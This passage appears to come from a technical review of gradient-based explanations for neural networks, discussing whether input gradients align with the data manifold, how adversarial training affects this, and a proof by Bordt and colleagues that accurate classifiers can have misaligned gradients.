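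Adversarial training improved alignment on all the datasets tested, which gives defenders of retraining a better argument than stability alone. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) treats stability and correctness as distinct properties, but takes a first theoretical step towards showing that adversarial robustness can improve the correctness of gradients. High accuracy does not guarantee alignment, since Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can make no test errors while nearly half of its gradients lie along the data and nearly half are perpendicular to it.

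They consider alignment necessary for an explanation, even when the perpendicular part of the gradient strongly affects the network's output. That is debatable, because a developer who wants to know why a network is vulnerable to adversarial examples may need that part. They do not consider alignment sufficient. A random direction along the data has a perfect alignment score of 1 but has nothing to do with the network, so it would stay the same if someone randomised all the network's weights.
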